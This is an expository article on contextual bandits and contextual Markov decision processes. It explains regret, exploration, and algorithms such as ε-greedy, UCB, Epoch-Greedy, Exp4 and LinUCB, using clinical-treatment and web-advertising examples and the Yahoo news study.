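# Contextual bandits and contextual Markov decision processes

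## What do bandits and Markov decision processes model, and what is a context?

Contextual bandits and contextual Markov decision processes are mathematical models of repeated decision-making under uncertainty. Each describes a family of related decision problems, and a variable called the context determines which one the decision-maker faces. The context could be a patient's medical history, the weight a robot arm is carrying, or the number from which a video game generates its next level. Both models belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its choices by observing their results. The contextual bandit extends the older multi-armed bandit, which covers a single choice made repeatedly. The contextual Markov decision process extends the older Markov decision process, which covers a sequence of choices in which each one affects what comes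 next.

A clinic that treats high blood pressure can illustrate the basic terms. The *agent* is whatever makes the choices, here a program that selects treatments. An *action* is one of its options: drug A, drug B, or no drug. After each action the agent receives a *reward*, a number that measures how good the result was, for example 1 if the patient is well six months later and 0 if not. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, based on what the agent observes. An *episode* is one run of the decision problem from start to end, and the *horizon* is the number of steps in it. If the clinic sees each patient once, each visit is an episode with horizon 1. If it follows each patient through twelve monthly visits, those visits form one episode with horizon 12.

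### One decision per patient

Suppose first that every patient comes once and that the clinic ignores differences between patients with the diagnosis. The clinic then faces a *multi-armed bandit*. In the version in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019), there are $T$ rounds. In each round, the agent picks one of $K$ actions, or "arms", and receives a reward between 0 and 1. Each arm has a fixed reward distribution, unknown to the agent, and each pull draws a new reward from it. The name refers to a gambler facing a row of slot machines that look the same but pay out differently. W. R. Thompson posed the problem in 1933 for clinical trials. Slivkins describes the original application as the design of "ethical" trials, which should yield useful data while harming as few patients as possible.

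The clinic never learns how a patient would have done on the other drug, so treating that patient well can conflict with learning how to treat later ones. The agent can *exploit* by giving the drug that looks best so far, or *explore* by giving a drug it knows less about.

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives an example of what can go wrong without exploration. Drug 1 always yields a reward of 1/2. Drug 2 yields 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise, so it is better on average. The agent tries each drug once and from then on gives whichever has the higher average so far. In a quarter of runs, the first patient on drug 2 gets a reward of 0. Drug 2's average is then 0 against 1/2 for drug 1, so the agent never gives it again and gets no new data to correct the mistake. Bad luck slightly later can have the same effect, so the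 agent gets stuck on drug 1 in at least a quarter of runs. The same greedy rule would work well if the clinic could see the result of both drugs for every patient.

The usual measure of such losses is *regret*. Write $\mu(a)$ for the average reward of arm $a$, $\mu^*$ for the average reward of the best arm, and $a_t$ for the arm the agent picks in round $t$. Then

$$R(T) = \mu^* \cdot T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t).$$

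The benchmark is an agent that always uses the best arm. In the unlucky run above, each patient given drug 1 adds 3/4 − 1/2 = 1/4 to the regret, so the regret reaches about 250 after a thousand patients and keeps growing in proportion to the number of patients. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than $T$, so its average regret per patient shrinks towards zero.

The simplest fix is to give a random drug to a small share of patients, a method known as ε-greedy. With a well-chosen share, its regret grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$. A better method, the upper confidence bound algorithm, adds a margin to each drug's average and gives the drug with the highest total. The margin is wide when the clinic has tried the drug only a few times and narrows as evidence comes in. This method's regret grows roughly as $\sqrt{T}$, and Foster and Rakhlin prove that no algorithm can improve on that rate in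 the worst case. Ignoring logarithmic factors, treating ten times as many patients multiplies regret by about 3.2 with this method, 4.6 with ε-greedy, and ten for an agent that keeps giving the wrong drug.

### Many decisions per patient

Treatment of high blood pressure rarely ends with one prescription. The patient comes back, and the drug that the clinic gave in March is part of the reason for what it finds in April. A *Markov decision process* (MDP) models this. In the form Foster and Rakhlin use, with horizon $H$, it is a tuple

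$$M = \left(\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \{P_h\}_{h=1}^{H}, \{R_h\}_{h=1}^{H}, d_1\right).$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of *states*, the situations the patient can be in, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions. The transition function $P_h(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that state $s'$ comes next if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. $R_h(s,a)$ is the distribution of the reward at that step, and $d_1$ is the distribution of the starting state. The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For this assumption to hold, the state must include any history that affects what happens next. In the hypertension model of *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, a patient with no history of heart disease or stroke is in a different state from a patient who had a stroke in an earlier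 year, because an earlier stroke raises the risk of another.

The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards, $r_1 + \dots + r_H$. The *value* of a policy $\pi$ is its expected return,

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_H\right],$$

and an optimal policy is one with the highest value.

A two-visit example shows why this differs from a bandit. Suppose blood pressure is either high or controlled. Controlled pressure at a visit earns 1, high pressure earns 0, and giving the drug subtracts 0.2 for side effects. A patient with high pressure has an 80% chance of controlled pressure at the next visit with the drug and a 10% chance without it. For a patient who arrives with high pressure, not treating at either visit has a value of 0.1, while treating only at the first visit has a value of −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6. The drug only lowers the reward at the visit where the clinic gives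 it, and its benefit comes at the next visit.

*Bridging Impulse Control of Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes a larger toy model with the same parts. The state combines the patient's condition (remission, slow relapse, aggressive relapse or death) with a blood marker that takes whole-number values from 0 to 40, which makes at most 164 states. At each of 50 visits, the clinic decides whether to treat. Treatment during remission rules out a relapse, and treatment during a relapse lowers the marker by one unit per visit, but every treatment has a cost. The policies considered include never treating, treating at random, and treating once the marker exceeds 3.

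When the agent cannot see the whole state, the model is a partially observable MDP (POMDP). The agent receives only observations that depend on the state, and it may need to remember earlier ones to act well. Low blood pressure in intensive care is a natural example because it has many possible underlying causes. *POPCORN* (2020) applies partially observed reinforcement learning to 10,142 intensive-care stays, each an episode of at most 71 actions.

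In ordinary reinforcement learning the agent does not know the transition probabilities, but it meets the *same* MDP in every episode. Regret carries over directly: in each episode the agent loses the difference between the value of the optimal policy and the value of the policy it used, and regret is the total over all episodes. Because the MDP stays the same, experience accumulates. Foster and Rakhlin estimate each transition probability by counting,

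$$\widehat{P}_h(s' \mid s, a) = \frac{n_h(s,a,s')}{n_h(s,a)},$$

where $n_h(s,a)$ is the number of past episodes in which the agent took action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, and $n_h(s,a,s')$ is the number of those in which $s'$ followed. If 40 earlier patients had high pressure at the third visit and took drug A, and 30 of them came back with controlled pressure, the estimate is 0.75, and it applies to the next patient as much as to the last.

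The agent can also use counts to find where it still needs to explore, which matters far more in a Markov decision process than in a bandit. Foster and Rakhlin describe a "combination lock" in which the only reward comes at the end and the agent chooses between two actions at each step. One action moves it forward, and the other puts the reward out of reach for the rest of the episode. With 20 steps, an agent choosing at random reaches the reward about once in a million episodes. If an algorithm instead adds a bonus for rarely tried state-action pairs, its regret grows only polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and steps.

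All of this assumes that the same transition probabilities apply to every patient. *Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning* drops that assumption. Its patients share the same states and the same 21 treatment choices, but it models each patient as a separate MDP with its own transition probabilities and rewards. Counts from forty patients then no longer establish what drug A will do for the forty-first.

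### Context and state

Suppose the clinic examines each patient before prescribing. Age, kidney function or an irregular heartbeat may change which drug works best, and the clinic caused none of them. A variable of this kind is called a *context*. It determines which problem in a family the agent faces, the agent's actions do not affect it, and it normally stays fixed for the whole episode. With contexts, finding the best single arm is no longer a very useful goal. As Slivkins points out, one arm may be excellent in some contexts and terrible in others, so the agent should look for the best policy from contexts to arms.

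Varatharajah and Berry (2022) tested this difference in *A Contextual-Bandit-Based Approach for Informed Decision-Making in Clinical Trials*. They replayed the records of the International Stroke Trial, in which 19,435 patients received aspirin, heparin, both or neither. They first ran an ordinary bandit over all patients, then ran one bandit for patients with atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat that can alter the response to heparin) and another for the rest. They report that, compared with random assignment, the ordinary bandit increased the share of patients who received the most suitable treatment by 64.34%, and the pair increased it by 72.63%. The gap of eight points is a rough guide at best, because the outcomes were simulated and the two set-ups used different estimates of the success rates. Simulation was necessary because nobody knows how a patient would have done on a drug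 they never took.

Leaving out a context can lead to wrong conclusions as well as waste information. *Deconfounded Warm-Start Thompson Sampling with Applications to Precision Medicine* (Jaiswal, Keyvanshokooh and Cao, 2025) gives the example of old records in which the sickest patients got the strongest medication and had the worst outcomes. An analyst who ignores severity may conclude that the medication does not work.

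The agent sees both states and contexts before it acts, but Foster and Rakhlin distinguish how it treats them. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries to control how the sequence of states unfolds. In a contextual bandit, it takes the sequence of contexts as given and tries only to earn as much reward as possible. In the clinic, a variable belongs in the state if a different prescription today could change its value at a later decision and the model is meant to capture that effect.

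A variable can be part of the state even if the agent's actions only partly determine it. *Optimization of anemia treatment in hemodialysis patients via reinforcement learning* (2015) notes that a patient's next state depends partly on the treatment and partly on factors the agent can't control, such as inflammation or blood loss. Haemoglobin is still a state variable because the treatment affects it.

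Blood pressure can be either a context or a state. If the clinic measures it once, prescribes once, and records the outcome six months later, the first reading is a context, because the prescription can't change a measurement already taken. The obesity example in *Bayesian Inference of Contextual Bandit Policies via Empirical Likelihood* (2026) works the same way. It models a single choice between two treatments, and its context includes the patient's baseline body mass index, which the treatments are meant to lower.

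In intensive care, by contrast, *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models acute low blood pressure over 48 hours, with a decision every hour. The state includes mean arterial pressure because a drug that raises it in one hour changes the reading used for the next decision.

*Boosted Distributional Reinforcement Learning* first includes blood pressure readings in the state, and a standard dose lowers systolic pressure by 5.5 mm Hg. It then uses regressions to forecast each patient's untreated pressure over the years, and reduces the state to ten health conditions such as "healthy" or "survival of a stroke". Blood pressure becomes one of the risk factors behind each patient's own transition probabilities, so it acts more like a context, which helps to determine which MDP the clinic faces.

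Choosing the wrong role for a variable can greatly reduce reward. Suppose the designer of the two-visit clinic treats every visit as a separate bandit round with blood pressure as the context. At high pressure, the reward is −0.2 for the drug and 0 for waiting. At controlled pressure, it is 0.8 for the drug and 1 for waiting. Waiting is better in both contexts, so the agent learns to wait. Its regret is zero, because regret compares its actions only with the best ones for the contexts that actually arrived, but its patients get 0.1 instead of the 0.6 they could have had. Bandit guarantees can hold even when contexts respond to the agent's past actions, but the regret they bound leaves out any harm the agent did by causing bad contexts.

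Calling everything a state would avoid the risk, but it can make the problem harder to learn. Foster and Rakhlin treat the contextual bandit with independently drawn contexts as an MDP with a horizon of 1, whose starting state is the context. A longer horizon adds transition probabilities to estimate, and the problem can include combination locks, where only one sequence of actions leads to the reward. Foster and Rakhlin describe the theory of exploration as essentially complete for one-step problems and still at the research frontier for long ones. When a treatment's effects end with the round, describing the situation with a context is safer and makes learning easier. In a contextual bandit, the context selects a one-step problem, and in a contextual MDP, it selects an entire MDP.

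## How does a contextual bandit generalise the ordinary bandit?

A contextual bandit adds one step to each round of an ordinary bandit, in which the learner sees some information about the current case before choosing. Each round $t$ goes as follows.

1. The learner observes a context $x_t$.
2. It picks one of the $K$ arms, $a_t$.
3. It observes the reward of that arm, $r_t$, and nothing about what the other arms would have paid.

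*The Epoch-Greedy Algorithm for Contextual Multi-armed Bandits* (Langford and Zhang, 2007) defines the problem with a single probability distribution $P$ over lists $(x, r_1, \dots, r_K)$, where $x$ is the context and $r_a$ is the reward of arm $a$. Each round, a new list is drawn independently from $P$. The learner sees $x$, chooses an arm $a$ using $x$ and what it saw in earlier rounds, and then sees only $r_a$. Because the list contains a reward for every arm, the arms it didn't choose also have definite rewards in that round, which the learner doesn't see.

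Their motivating problem was matching adverts to web pages. The page, perhaps with the visitor's profile, is the context, the adverts are the arms, and a click brings in revenue. They argue that decisions without any context are rare in practice.

Other definitions make weaker assumptions about the contexts. Foster and Rakhlin let contexts arrive in any order and require only that the reward distribution be determined by the context and the arm. Slivkins points out that this allows a limited kind of change over time. Suppose a website gets sports readers in the morning and cookery readers in the evening. An advert for running shoes then gets more clicks in the morning, which breaks the ordinary bandit's assumption that each arm has a fixed reward distribution. A contextual bandit assumes only that the click rate within each group of readers stays fixed, and this can hold even as the mix of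 readers changes. A context can also include the day of the week, or a list of the arms available in that round if some adverts have been withdrawn.

### Before the name

Statisticians worked on this problem long before it was called the contextual bandit. In *A One-Armed Bandit Problem with a Concomitant Variable* (1979), Woodroofe considered a choice between two arms, only one of which was uncertain. *One-armed bandit process with a covariate* (2013) sets out the assumptions. The reward distribution of one arm, given the patient's covariate $x$, is known. The other arm gives a reward of $x - \theta + \varepsilon$, where $\theta$ is unknown and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with mean zero. Rewards are discounted by a constant factor each round.

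Woodroofe found, with some surprise, that a "myopic" rule is asymptotically optimal here. This rule is greedy, like the one that could get stuck on the worse drug in the previous section's two-drug example.

The covariate explains the difference. Suppose the known treatment has an average reward of 0, so the new one is better for every patient with $x > \theta$. A run of bad luck may push the clinic's estimate of $\theta$ too high, and the clinic then stops giving the new treatment to most patients. But patients with a high enough $x$ still get it, and their results correct the estimate for everyone. The variation among patients therefore provides the exploration. This works because a single $\theta$ applies to all of them, and only if $x$ varies widely enough for such patients to keep arriving.

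*Productization Challenges of Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) lists some later names for the problem, including bandits with covariates, with side observations and with side information. It also mentions "associative reinforcement learning", and credits Langford and Zhang with the current name, "contextual bandits". Lu, Pál and Pál (2010) still explained "context" as side information in *Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits*.

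### From the best arm to the best policy

Take the website again, and suppose that half its visitors are sports readers and half are cookery readers. It has two adverts, and each visitor sees one of them. The click rates are:

| | Running shoes | Saucepans |
|---|---|---|
| Sports readers | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Cookery readers | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| All visitors | 0.55 | 0.40 |

An ordinary bandit algorithm ignores the type of reader and uses only the bottom row. It learns to show running shoes to everybody and gets 0.55 clicks a round. A policy that shows shoes to sports readers and saucepans to cookery readers gets (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.70. Even if the ordinary algorithm knew from the start which single advert was best, it would get 0.15 fewer clicks a round than this policy, or 1,500 fewer over 10,000 visitors. Its regret by the ordinary definition would still be zero, because that definition compares it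 only with the best single arm.

A contextual bandit changes the comparison. Write $\mu(x,a)$ for the average reward of arm $a$ in context $x$, and $\pi^*(x)$ for the arm with the highest average in that context. The regret is

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[\mu\big(x_t, \pi^*(x_t)\big) - \mu(x_t, a_t)\Big].$$

The benchmark is now the policy $\pi^*$, which can pick a different arm in every round. Against this benchmark, showing shoes to everybody has a regret of 0.15 per round, so total regret grows in proportion to the number of visitors.

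A contextual bandit with only one possible context is an ordinary bandit. A policy is then just a choice of one arm, the average $\mu(x,a)$ depends only on $a$, and the formula reduces to the ordinary regret of the previous section.

Langford and Zhang use a more flexible benchmark. They fix a set of policies, called hypotheses, in advance and measure regret against the best policy in that set. The set could contain every decision tree of a certain size. If it contains only policies that ignore the context, the benchmark falls back to 0.55 and the problem is an ordinary bandit again. If it contains only rules based on the day of the week, and the mix of readers is the same every day, no policy in the set beats 0.55 either. Low regret therefore means only that the learner does nearly as well as the best policy in the set. A larger set can contain a better policy, but the learner has more candidates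 to tell apart.

### One bandit per context

The obvious way to learn the best policy is to run a separate bandit algorithm for each context. The website keeps one set of averages for sports readers and another for cookery readers, and each visitor updates only the set for their own type.

The regret of this method follows from the regret of its parts. Suppose there are $N$ contexts and that context $x$ turns up $n_x$ times in $T$ rounds. The upper confidence bound algorithm loses about $\sqrt{K n_x}$ in those rounds, leaving out logarithms. The total over all contexts is largest when they are equally common, so

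$$\sum_{x} \sqrt{K n_x} \;\le\; N \sqrt{K \cdot \frac{T}{N}} = \sqrt{K N T}.$$

Foster and Rakhlin prove the exact version, in which the expected regret for rewards between 0 and 1 is at most a constant times $\sqrt{KNT \log(eKNT)}$ for any sequence of contexts. Slivkins notes that a careless calculation would give a factor of $N$ instead of $\sqrt{N}$, because it would treat every context as if it occurred in all $T$ rounds, when the rounds are divided among the contexts.

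With two adverts and two types of reader, the bound for separate bandits is only about 1.4 times that of an ordinary bandit, and knowing the type adds 0.15 clicks a round. Suppose the website also records each visitor's town, one of 500, and that the town makes no difference to clicks. There are now 1,000 contexts, but the best policy still earns 0.70 clicks a round. Going by the bounds alone, without constants or logarithms, separate bandits overtake a single ordinary bandit after about 15 visitors if the context is the type of reader, and after about 83,000 if it also includes the town. These figures indicate only the scale of the effect. Including the town takes so much longer because the algorithm has to learn which advert suits each type of reader from scratch in every town.

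Contexts multiply quickly. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a visitor already make more than a million combinations. With 10 arms, a million contexts and ten million rounds, the bound is

$$\sqrt{10 \times 10^6 \times 10^7} = 10^7,$$

which is the number of rounds. Since no reward is above 1 or below 0, even the worst possible learner loses no more than that, so the bound guarantees nothing. The reason is plain from the averages: each context has come up about ten times, which is enough to try each arm once. Bringing the bound down to a loss of 0.1 per round would take a billion rounds, even without the logarithm.

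A better algorithm can't avoid this if the contexts are unrelated, because the problem is then a million separate bandits and learning about one doesn't help with the others. It is even worse when contexts never repeat. Foster and Rakhlin observe that a doctor might never see exactly the same medical history twice, in which case a separate bandit for each history would have only one patient to learn from.

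### One arm per policy

Treating each policy as an arm also turns the problem into one large ordinary bandit. To "pull" a policy, the learner looks at the context and shows whatever advert the policy prescribes. The website has four policies. Showing shoes to everybody earns 0.55 on average, showing saucepans to everybody earns 0.40, the matching policy earns 0.70, and its reverse, which shows saucepans to sports readers and shoes to cookery readers, earns 0.25. If contexts are independent draws from a fixed distribution, each policy has a fixed average reward, as an arm does in an ordinary bandit. The best arm is then the best policy, so an ordinary algorithm is now compared with the right benchmark.

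Treating each policy as an arm creates too many arms when there are many contexts, because a problem with $K$ arms and $N$ contexts has $K^N$ policies. With two adverts and two types of reader, there are four policies and four click rates to learn. With two adverts and twenty types of reader, there are 40 click rates but more than a million policies.

Most of that exploration is unnecessary, as Langford and Zhang explain. Suppose the learner pulls "shoes for everybody", and a sports reader sees the shoes and clicks. An ordinary bandit algorithm credits the click to that one policy. But the matching policy would also have shown this reader shoes, so the click is equally good evidence for it. Each pull gives information about every policy that would have made the same choice in the same context. If the set includes every possible policy, that is one in $K$ of them.

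To use this information, the learner can show random adverts for $n$ rounds and then score any policy $\pi$ by

$$\widehat{V}(\pi) = \frac{K}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[\pi(x_t) = a_t\big],$$

where the last factor is 1 if the policy agrees with the advert shown and 0 if not. A random advert agrees with the policy only once in $K$ rounds, and multiplying by $K$ makes up for that. For the matching policy and a sports reader, the random advert is the shoes half the time, the reader clicks with probability 0.8, and the click counts double. The average is ½ × 0.8 × 2 = 0.8, which is the true click rate. Langford and Zhang prove that the estimate is correct on average for every policy.

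With twenty types of reader, showing random adverts to a thousand visitors gives about 500 visitors on which to evaluate each of the million policies. A bandit that treated the policies as unrelated arms would have tried at most a thousand of them, once each. The amount of data needed to score every policy accurately grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies, and going from four policies to a million multiplies that logarithm by ten.

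The regret bound likewise doesn't depend on the number of contexts. Slivkins gives a bound of order $\sqrt{KT \log m}$ for a set of $m$ policies, which the Exp4 algorithm achieves. With ten arms, ten million rounds and a million policies, this expression is roughly 37,000, or less than half a per cent of the rounds. Exp4 updates a weight for every policy in every round, so it is too slow for very large sets.

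If the set contains all $K^N$ policies, however, then $\log m = N \log K$ and the bound is $\sqrt{KNT \log K}$. Apart from logarithms, this matches the bound for running one bandit per context, and it again guarantees nothing for the million contexts above. With many contexts, sharing data between policies helps only if the learner can rule out most policies beforehand, which requires some assumption about how contexts resemble one another.

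### What supervised learning reveals

A contextual bandit resembles supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labelled with the right answer. The context corresponds to the example, and the arm to the label the program gives it. The difference is that a bandit learner sees only the reward of the arm it chose. Slivkins describes a "full-feedback" version of the contextual bandit, in which the learner sees the reward of every arm after each round. Finding the policy that would have collected the most reward on such data is a known supervised learning problem, cost-sensitive classification. Ordinary classification is the case where the correct label has a reward of 1 and all others have a reward of 0.

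With full feedback, the learner sees the reward of every action, so it has no reason to explore. Under bandit feedback, a program that sorts pictures into ten categories and guesses wrong learns only that its guess was wrong, and any of the other nine could be correct. With just two categories, a wrong guess reveals the right answer, so the problem is supervised learning again. This isn't true of two adverts, because a visitor might click on both or neither, so ignoring one doesn't show whether they would have clicked on the other.

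A bandit learner's data therefore depend on its own choices. If the website has shown shoes to every sports reader so far, it cannot learn from its records how sports readers respond to saucepans. Langford and Zhang avoid this problem by learning only from rounds in which the advert was chosen at random. For each of those rounds, they assign a reward of $K$ times the observed reward to the advert shown and 0 to every other advert. These assigned rewards are wrong in any single round but right on average, so a supervised learning program can use them as if every advert's reward had been observed.

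The entries are noisier because they can be as large as $K$ instead of 1, and the error bound in Slivkins's analysis implies that the learner needs about $K$ times as many rounds for the same accuracy. With ten adverts, ten visitors who each saw a random one give the learner about as much information as one visitor whose response to all ten is known.

The website can favour the adverts that look best while it collects data, provided that every advert keeps some chance of appearing. If it records the probability $p$ with which it chose each advert, it can multiply the reward by $1/p$ instead of $K$, and the estimate is still right on average. The smaller an advert's chance of appearing, the noisier the estimate for the policies that would have shown it.

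## How can a bandit learner apply what it saw in one context to another?

A click from one visitor is evidence about another only if the learner assumes that the two are alike in some respect. The usual way to make such an assumption is to fix a *function class* before learning starts, which is a set $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that each predict the average reward of every arm in every context. The learner looks for the function that best fits the data from all contexts together. An observation in one context can therefore make the learner trust a function less in every other context.

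Suppose the website has two adverts, two types of reader and 500 towns, and every click rate is a whole percentage from 0 to 100. If the class contains only functions that do not depend on the town, each function specifies four click rates, so there are $101^4$ candidates, or about a hundred million. If click rates may differ from town to town, each function specifies 2,000 rates, and there are $101^{2000}$ candidates. A click from a sports reader in one town changes the estimate for sports readers in all 500 towns with the small class, but only in that town with the large one.

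For a class of $|\mathcal{F}|$ functions, Foster and Rakhlin give the best possible regret as being of order

$$\sqrt{KT \log|\mathcal{F}|}.$$

The logarithm is about 18.5 for the small class and 9,230 for the large one, so ignoring the towns makes this target about 22 times smaller. The target has the same form as the bound for Exp4, with functions in place of policies. With ten arms, ten million rounds and a million functions, it is again about 37,000, up to constants, regardless of the number of contexts.

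The guarantee normally depends on *realizability*, the strong assumption that the true average reward function $\mu$ is one of the candidates. If saucepans sell better in some towns than in others, no function in the small class is right, and more data won't fix that.

Realizability reduces worst-case regret very little. Agarwal, Dudík and colleagues (2012) proved in *Contextual Bandit Learning with Predictable Rewards* that for any algorithm there is a realizable problem on which its regret is at least of order $\sqrt{KT \log|\mathcal{F}| / \log K}$. Their hard case has a few unrelated contexts, each with one arm whose expected reward is slightly higher than the others'. With ten arms and six contexts, there are a million ways to place the better arms, so $\mathcal{F}$ contains a million functions. The learner has to solve six separate bandit problems, and over ten million rounds the formula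 gives a regret of about 24,500.

At the other extreme, they showed that every set of policies has some matching function class for which regret stops growing with the number of rounds. Their algorithm for both results, Regressor Elimination, keeps a list of all the functions still consistent with the data. This is impractical for a large class, so most later work tries to reach the same regret by calling a *regression oracle*, an ordinary supervised-learning routine that fits a function to the observed rewards.

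### Epoch-Greedy

Epoch-Greedy, Langford and Zhang's algorithm, works with a set of $m$ policies and does not require realizability. It learns from rounds in which it picks an arm at random, and it multiplies the observed reward to make up for the rewards it did not see, a method known as *importance weighting*. With four adverts, a click counts as 4 for the advert shown and 0 for the other three.

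If an advert has a true click rate of 0.3, its recorded reward is 4 in 7.5% of random rounds and 0 otherwise. The average equals the true rate, but the variance is 1.11, about five times that of the clicks.

How many random rounds should there be? After $n$ of them, the learner can pick a policy whose average reward is within about $\sqrt{K \ln m / n}$ of the best. Suppose that it explores for $n$ rounds, losing at most 1 in each, and then follows the chosen policy to the end. The total regret is at most about

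$$n + T\sqrt{\frac{K \ln m}{n}}.$$

The first term rises with $n$ and the second falls. Setting them equal gives $n^{3/2} = T\sqrt{K \ln m}$, so

$$n = T^{2/3}(K \ln m)^{1/3},$$

and the regret is of the same order. With ten arms, ten million rounds and a million policies, this is about 240,000, compared with the target of 37,000.

The calculation requires knowing $T$ in advance. Epoch-Greedy avoids this by dividing time into epochs, each with one random round followed by a run of rounds that use the best policy found so far. The run in epoch $\ell$ lasts about $\sqrt{\ell / (K \ln m)}$ rounds, so that its expected regret matches that of the random round. In the example, the run lasts about ten rounds by the 13,800th epoch and about 42 rounds by the 240,000th. Langford and Zhang prove that a schedule of this kind keeps regret within three times the best bound available to a learner who knows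 $T$.

The exponent is two-thirds because Epoch-Greedy discards data. It never learns from the rounds in which it follows its best policy, because those rounds show the reward only for the arm that the policy chose. In the example, ten million rounds contain about 308,000 epochs, so Epoch-Greedy learns from about 3% of visitors.

Exp4 keeps a weight for each policy and learns from every round. It picks each arm with a probability that depends on the total weight of the policies recommending it, then uses the importance-weighted reward to raise the weights of the policies that recommended the chosen arm. It reaches the $\sqrt{T}$ rate without assuming that contexts are independent draws, but it is slow for large sets of policies. Epoch-Greedy can use any available supervised-learning program to search for the best policy. Langford and Zhang ended by asking whether one algorithm could combine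 the strengths of both.

The 2014 algorithm ILOVETOCONBANDITS gets the better rate by repeatedly calling a classification program. Foster and Rakhlin (2020) point out in *Beyond UCB* that the classification problem is intractable for most sets of policies, so real implementations use approximations, and that the algorithm has to store all its past data. Predicting rewards is usually computationally easier than classifying contexts by their best arm.

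### LinUCB

The simplest useful function class contains linear functions. Describe each context by a list of $d$ numbers $x$, called features, and assume that arm $a$ has an average reward of $x^\top \theta_a$, where the coefficients $\theta_a$ are unknown. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, built the LinUCB algorithm on this assumption. For each arm it keeps two running totals over the earlier rounds $s$ in which it chose that arm:

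$$A_a = I + \sum_s x_s x_s^\top, \qquad b_a = \sum_s r_s x_s.$$

The least-squares estimate of the coefficients is $\hat\theta_a = A_a^{-1} b_a$. The identity matrix $I$ pulls the estimate slightly towards zero and lets the algorithm compute it before any data arrive. When a new context $x$ appears, LinUCB chooses the arm with the highest score

$$x^\top \hat\theta_a + \alpha\sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1} x}.$$

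The first term is the predicted reward. The second is a bonus for uncertainty, like the margin in the upper confidence bound algorithm. The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus.

Suppose a news site describes readers by their interest in sport and in cookery. It has shown one article to 99 readers who care only about sport, and 50 of them clicked. Then $A_a$ has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, and the estimated coefficients are 0.5 for sport and 0 for cookery. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the scores for three new readers are:

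| Reader | Features | Prediction | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sport only | (1, 0) | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| Both | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Cookery only | (0, 1) | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The site has never shown the article to a reader with both interests, but it has a prediction for one. That prediction is less certain than the one for a sports reader and more certain than the one for a cookery reader.

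LinUCB's regret in any round is at most twice the bonus of the chosen arm, provided that every true average lies within one bonus of its prediction. This condition holds with high probability if $\alpha$ is large enough. Under this condition, the best arm's score is at least its true average. LinUCB picks the arm with the highest score, so the chosen arm's score is also at least the best arm's true average. Since the chosen arm's score exceeds its own true average by at most twice its bonus, the two arms' true averages differ by at most that amount.

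The bonuses must shrink because every choice adds to $A_a$ and reduces the uncertainty for all contexts with similar features. With $d$ features, there are only $d$ independent directions of uncertainty. Foster and Rakhlin analyze a version in which the features describe the context and the arm together and all arms share one list of coefficients. They prove that the quantities under the square root add up to at most $2d\ln(1 + T/d)$ over all rounds. With 20 features and ten million rounds, the total is at most about 525, so the average is at most about 0.00005. Regret then grows roughly as $d\sqrt{T}$, whatever the number of contexts or arms.

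### The Yahoo news study

Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on the panel of Yahoo's front page that highlighted one news article for each visitor. In May 2009 the site showed randomly chosen articles on a random share of visits and recorded the clicks. The researchers tuned each algorithm on one day's records, about 4.7 million events, and compared the algorithms on about 36 million events from a later week.

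The records contain only the reader's response to the article shown, so the researchers used a replay method. They went through the events in order and had the algorithm choose an article for each one. If it chose the article that the reader had seen, they counted the event and the algorithm learned from it. Otherwise, they skipped the event. Because the site had chosen among $K$ articles at random, the method keeps one event in $K$ whatever the algorithm does. Li and colleagues proved that the result is right on average if visits are independent of one another.

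They reduced more than 1,000 facts about each reader to six numbers: five for the reader's closeness to each of five groups of readers with similar tastes, and a constant. They also simulated a common setup in which an algorithm explores on part of the traffic and the site shows everyone else the article with the highest current estimated click rate. The table gives the click rates for the traffic without exploration, as multiples of the rate for random articles.

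| Algorithm | All data | 1% of data |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy, no reader features | 1.596 | 1.234 |
| Upper confidence bound, no reader features | 1.594 | 1.354 |
| ε-greedy with a linear model for each article | 1.769 | 1.262 |
| One upper confidence bound bandit per reader group | 1.781 | 1.398 |
| LinUCB, separate coefficients for each article | 1.795 | 1.382 |
| LinUCB, some coefficients shared by all articles | 1.730 | 1.482 |

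The main result was LinUCB's 12.5% gain over ε-greedy without features, but most of that gain came from knowing something about the reader. Five separate bandits did nearly as well as LinUCB, and so did ε-greedy with the same linear models. All of these methods beat the best possible score without features, which was 1.615 for the best fixed choice of articles in hindsight.

Sharing made a larger difference when data were scarce. With 1% of the data, the version of LinUCB that shared information between articles was 20% ahead of plain ε-greedy and 7% ahead of the version that didn't. With all the data, it was slightly behind the latter. Each figure comes from a single run, so small gaps in the table mean little.

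### When optimism fails

LinUCB uses *optimism*, meaning that the learner acts as though each arm were as good as the data still allow. The same idea extends to any function class. The learner keeps every function that fits the past data nearly as well as the best one, and picks the arm with the highest predicted reward under any of them. This works very badly for some classes, and Foster and Rakhlin give a simple example.

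There are $N$ contexts and two arms. The good arm always gives a reward of 1/2 and the bad arm always gives 0. The class contains this true reward function and $N$ others. Function $i$ agrees with the true function except in context $i$, where it predicts 0 for the good arm and 1 for the bad arm. Each time a new context $i$ appears, function $i$ still fits all the data, because it is correct in every other context. The bad arm could therefore give 1, so the optimistic learner tries it and forgoes a reward of 1/2.

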